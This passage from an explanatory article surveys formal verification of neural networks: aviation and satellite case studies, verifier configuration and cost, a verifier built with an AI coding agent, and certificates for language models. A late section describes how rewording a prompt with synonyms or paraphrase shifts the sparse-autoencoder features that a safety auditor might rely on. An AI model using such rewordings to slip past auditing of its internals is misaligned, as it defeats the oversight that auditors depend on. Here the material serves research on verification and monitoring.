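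A local monotonicity property can hold even when the network is not monotonic. Suppose the estimate of remaining life should only fall as a wear indicator rises. The local property fixes one starting point and requires the estimate to stay at or below its value there. Since that value is a known number, the verifier needs only one copy of the network. If the estimate is 100 hours at the starting point, 80 hours after a 10% shift in the indicator and 90 hours after a 20% shift, the local property holds, even though the estimate rises by ten hours between the two shifts as wear gets worse.

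The robustness property has a smaller limitation. It covers changes to only sixteen readings, which are at most 4% of a network's input, and a drifting sensor may distort more. The if-then properties are the closest to what a maintenance engineer would specify, but they are useful only if their ranges cover real operation.

### What the regulator concluded

Collins used this estimator in a joint project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which ended with a report in April 2023. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* says that formal methods can help show that a network meets several key objectives in the agency's draft guidance on machine learning. The summary cites the results on the bearing network as concrete evidence. It also says that the tools need to become more scalable and more widely applicable, and it recommends no particular tool.

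EASA did not approve the network for use on aircraft as part of this demonstration. The estimator supported maintenance on the ground, where a wrong answer is less dangerous than in flight. Collins had a commercial interest in a favourable conclusion. Cofer's slides list "positioning Collins as a tech leader" among the project's goals.

These documents use some terms differently from research papers. Cofer uses "stability" for a network's response to small changes around known data, which verification researchers call local robustness. In the slides, "robustness" means behaviour near the edge of the conditions the system was designed for.

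The project's results fed into MLEAP, a larger project that EASA ran with Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* describes MLEAP's task as recommending methods and tools that applicants could use to meet the agency's requirements. So the 2023 report was an early step towards evidence that a regulator would accept, and companies still had to work out what would be sufficient.

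Cofer takes quite a restrictive view of what is feasible. For functions whose failure could be catastrophic, Cofer proposes in the slides starting with networks that have a few well-defined numerical inputs, which rules out images. Ordinary testing might be enough for functions whose failure would have minor effects.

According to the slides, Marabou was also used on a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. It proved that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. It also found a case in which the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. For an engineer, the second result may be more useful than the proof because it identifies a specific fault. A related demonstration with Boeing test aircraft included a conventional backup planner and a monitor that could switch to it, so safety did not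 depend on verification alone.

### Satellites and function approximation

Thales, the French aerospace and defence company, has applied Marabou to networks that detect faults in satellite components. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) wanted to run the detector on board the satellite so that it could detect problems earlier. They used Marabou to measure how much an input can change before the network's output becomes unstable.

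Engineers can compare the input change that a network is proven to tolerate with the noise they expect from a sensor. If Marabou proves that an output is stable for input changes of up to 0.03, and noise never exceeds 0.02, then noise alone cannot change that output. Engineers would also want to know whether a fault detector misses real faults, which local robustness cannot show.

Collins has presented a method that checks a neural network's correctness. Arthur Clavière gave the talk, which MathWorks featured in its *Top 10 Countdown* in early 2026. According to MathWorks, the method divides the input space into regions and uses a verifier to try to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold throughout each region.

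Suppose a network replaces a known function g, and the permitted error is 0.1. In one region, g lies between 2.00 and 2.04. If the verifier proves that the network's output there lies between 1.94 and 2.10, the error cannot exceed 0.1. If the proof fails, it may succeed on a smaller region, because g varies less within it.

This is a much stronger result than robustness, but it requires a known function to compare with, so it suits networks that replace a lookup table or a slow calculation, as in ACAS Xu. The network must also have few inputs. Dividing each input into ten intervals gives 100,000 regions for five inputs and 10 billion for ten, so a uniform division would be infeasible for the bearing network, which has 400 inputs.

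### Fitting the problem to the tool

Before running a verifier, a user has to configure it. The choices include whether to split inputs or units, how to approximate the network, whether to use 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, and how many cases to process at once without filling the GPU's memory. Kaulen and colleagues note that PyRAT's mode and type of approximation can be selected separately for each benchmark. A poor choice usually slows verification or produces an "unknown" result, and lower numerical precision also increases the risk of a false proof.

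Unsupported operations are a more serious problem, because people often work around them by changing the network. One competition benchmark comes from a learned index, in which networks predict where a database stores a record. In the original design, a first network selects one of several others. Verifiers could not easily handle this selection step, so the benchmark's designers trained a single larger network to replace them all. A proof about the larger network does not apply to the original design.

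Sometimes the network is acceptable but the property format is too limited. The power-grid benchmark, ml4acopf, is a good example. Its network predicts settings for a grid from the demand for power, and the user wants the settings to respect physical limits. On an idealised line without losses, the flow of power is

flow = (v₁ · v₂ / X) · sin(θ₁ − θ₂)

where v₁ and v₂ are the voltages at the two ends, θ₁ and θ₂ are their phase angles, and X is a constant of the line. VNN-LIB could not express a sine. The benchmark's designers therefore added a second part to the network, which takes the predicted settings and computes how badly they break each limit. The property then only has to say that this number stays below a tolerance.

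With both voltages at 1, X = 0.5 and an angle difference of 0.3, the flow is about 0.59. If the line's limit is 0.5, the added part returns a violation of 0.09, which is within a tolerance of 0.1.

The rewriting shortens the property but makes the network harder to verify. The prediction part uses only linear layers and ReLU, but the added part contains sines, cosines, squares and sigmoids, so splitting on ReLU signs is no longer a complete method. The user also has to trust the added part. If its formula had a wrong sign, the verifier's proof would be valid but about the wrong quantity. Ladner and colleagues also report the designers' caveat that the changes in demand do not exactly match physical laws.

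A benchmark on aircraft taxiing tests a property that compares the network's output with a linear function of its input, which VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express. The benchmark works around this by adding a connection that copies the inputs to the output and a layer that computes the comparison. Version 2.0 supports such linear relations, so the workaround should no longer be necessary. The benchmark also replaces the aircraft's camera with a network that generates images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers describing the surroundings. This reduces the input to four numbers, but the proof covers only generated images, not everything a real camera might see.

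### Paying for the answers

Computing costs affect even the competition's organisers. The time limits in the 2026 benchmarks add up to 147.5 hours per tool, or about 1,900 hours if all 13 tools used all of it. Ladner and colleagues cite the high cost of renting machines as a reason for releasing their evaluation platform.

For a single user, the tasks that take the most time are those that never finish. In Kaulen's first run of α,β-CROWN for the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, 2,994 of the 60,000 robustness checks timed out at 1,000 seconds. Run one after another, these checks alone would take 832 hours, or nearly five weeks, without producing any answers.

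The timeouts were also unevenly distributed. On one of the six networks, 14.33% of checks timed out, almost three times the overall rate. If each network had the same number of checks, that network accounted for almost half of all timeouts. A company budgeting for verification should therefore test a sample of checks on its own network instead of relying on an average from others. All six networks had been trained to be easier to verify, so an ordinary network of similar size would probably do worse.

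A higher time limit would settle some of these cases, but nobody can predict how many, so the user also needs a plan for the rest.

### A verifier written in two months

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built the verifier Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Writing a verifier used to take a research group years. Vibecheck came second in the 2026 competition. It combines most of the methods described earlier, including bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets and integer programming, with a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver that its developers call "maybe new".

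Both developers brought relevant experience to the two months of work. They also work on the older verifier nnenum, and Bak helps write the competition's reports, so they knew which methods to ask for and could recognise a bad result. The competition also gave them an unusually good set of tests, with hundreds of networks and properties, and programming agents do well when they can quickly check whether their code works. Vibecheck is therefore good evidence that experts can now implement known verification methods quickly, but weaker evidence about inventing new methods or about what a company without such experts could do.

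Whether to trust Vibecheck's code is harder to judge. Its developers call it "vibe-coded", which usually means letting an AI write the program and judging it by its behaviour instead of reading every line. Its clean record in the regular track is evidence that it is reliable, but most of the benchmarks were public beforehand, so the record is weaker evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar network with an unusual layer.

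Proof certificates become more attractive when AI makes code easy to produce, because experts could leave the verifier to AI and spend their time on the checker. Having AI write a second verifier and comparing the results would be a weaker safeguard, since both verifiers might copy the same mistake from public code.

Ladner and Althoff (2026) used AI to help with both the code and the mathematics of their study, *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. They confirmed the mathematics with the proof checker Lean and checked the code with unit tests. Lean's guarantee therefore doesn't cover the program that produced their measurements.

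### How large a network can be

The competition's largest network, the image classifier VGG16 (138 million parameters), comes with 18 tasks, which range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. When only one value can change, the permitted inputs form a line segment, and most units probably stay on or off along its whole length. The verifier then has few cases to check separately, however large the network is. A proof for a handful of pixels covers only changes to those pixels, but the user of a camera system would also care about fog, glare and unfamiliar viewpoints.

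The competition's vision transformers have about 1,800 times fewer parameters than VGG16. Their designers made them shallow and narrow, with two or three layers and three attention heads, and replaced layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, with a form that is easier to verify. The networks label only about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the properties to be proved allow each pixel to change by only 1/255. Proofs about these networks are useful for testing verifiers, but nobody would deploy the networks themselves.

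### Language models

The most ambitious recent attempt, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), applies a method based on zonotopes to all of GPT-2, an old and small language model with 124 million parameters in 12 blocks. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. The property to be verified is that small changes to the embeddings don't change which next token the model predicts, out of a vocabulary of 50,257.

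At a radius of 0.002, the method initially certified 27 of 50 samples (54%), but the experiments revealed two false certificates. The method includes a safety multiplier that makes the certificates more cautious. Raising it from 1.5 to 2.0 removed the errors but lowered the share of certified samples to 40%. With the higher multiplier, no false certificate appeared in 450 checks, 150 on GPT-2 and 300 on BERT-tiny, a text classifier with 4.4 million parameters.

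The multiplier of 2.0 was chosen because the observed errors disappeared, so it is a safety factor like those engineers use for bridges. It may be sensible, but 450 checks cannot establish that it is large enough for every input.

Even a flawless certificate would prove only a narrow property. A radius of 0.002 is so small that the region around a word probably contains no other word. The certificate would therefore not show what happens when someone uses a synonym, and Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of cases. The certificate also covers only one token, while an answer may have hundreds. People mostly want to know whether an answer is true or harmful, and nobody has expressed either as a formal property.

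*Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) uses zonotopes for fairness and toxicity certificates, which are also defined on embeddings. This avoids listing every possible rewording, but a proof can fail at a point that corresponds to no sentence, like the age code of 2.8769 in the SOCRATES example.

Ladner and Althoff take individual parts of a model instead. To understand what a language model is doing, researchers often train a replacement network to imitate one of its layers, using units, called features, that people can label. A safety auditor might see that a feature labelled "pathogen" is active and block a request. This works only if the replacement imitates the layer accurately, so Ladner and Althoff use a verifier to bound the difference. For one type of replacement, the sparse autoencoder, the property is

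for all H in a given set: ‖H − SAE(H)‖∞ ≤ δ

where H is the list of values inside the model and SAE(H) is the autoencoder's reconstruction. In the first layer of GPT-2, they proved a bound δ below 1 for a typical sentence. That is not very reassuring, because rewording a sentence can change the model's own values by about as much. Later layers did worse. Training the autoencoder with the verifier's bounds lowered the proven error by about 90% in layer 6, yet only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest when the input changed.

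Attacks that reword the input show how much an auditor could miss. In the worst layer of GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym left roughly eight or nine of the autoencoder's top 20 features in place, and rephrasing the whole sentence left about two. For Gemma 2 2B, the corresponding numbers were roughly 15 and 10. These numbers come from searches, which may have missed worse rewordings.

The proofs may not cover every permitted rewording. Ideally, a verifier would compute the set of values at layer 6 by passing every permitted rewording through the first five layers. Verifiers do not yet scale to the full model, so Ladner and Althoff ran sample rewordings through it and built a separate set at each layer from the results. A rewording they did not sample could produce values outside these sets.

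One proposal for closing this gap is to verify one block at a time and join the results. Suppose a verifier proves that a block's outputs always lie between −2 and 2. If the next block has been verified for inputs between −3 and 3, the two proofs can be joined. If it has been verified only for inputs between −0.4 and 0.4, they can't be joined, because that range is five times too small. The verified input sets for layer 6 of GPT-2 are currently too small by the same factor.
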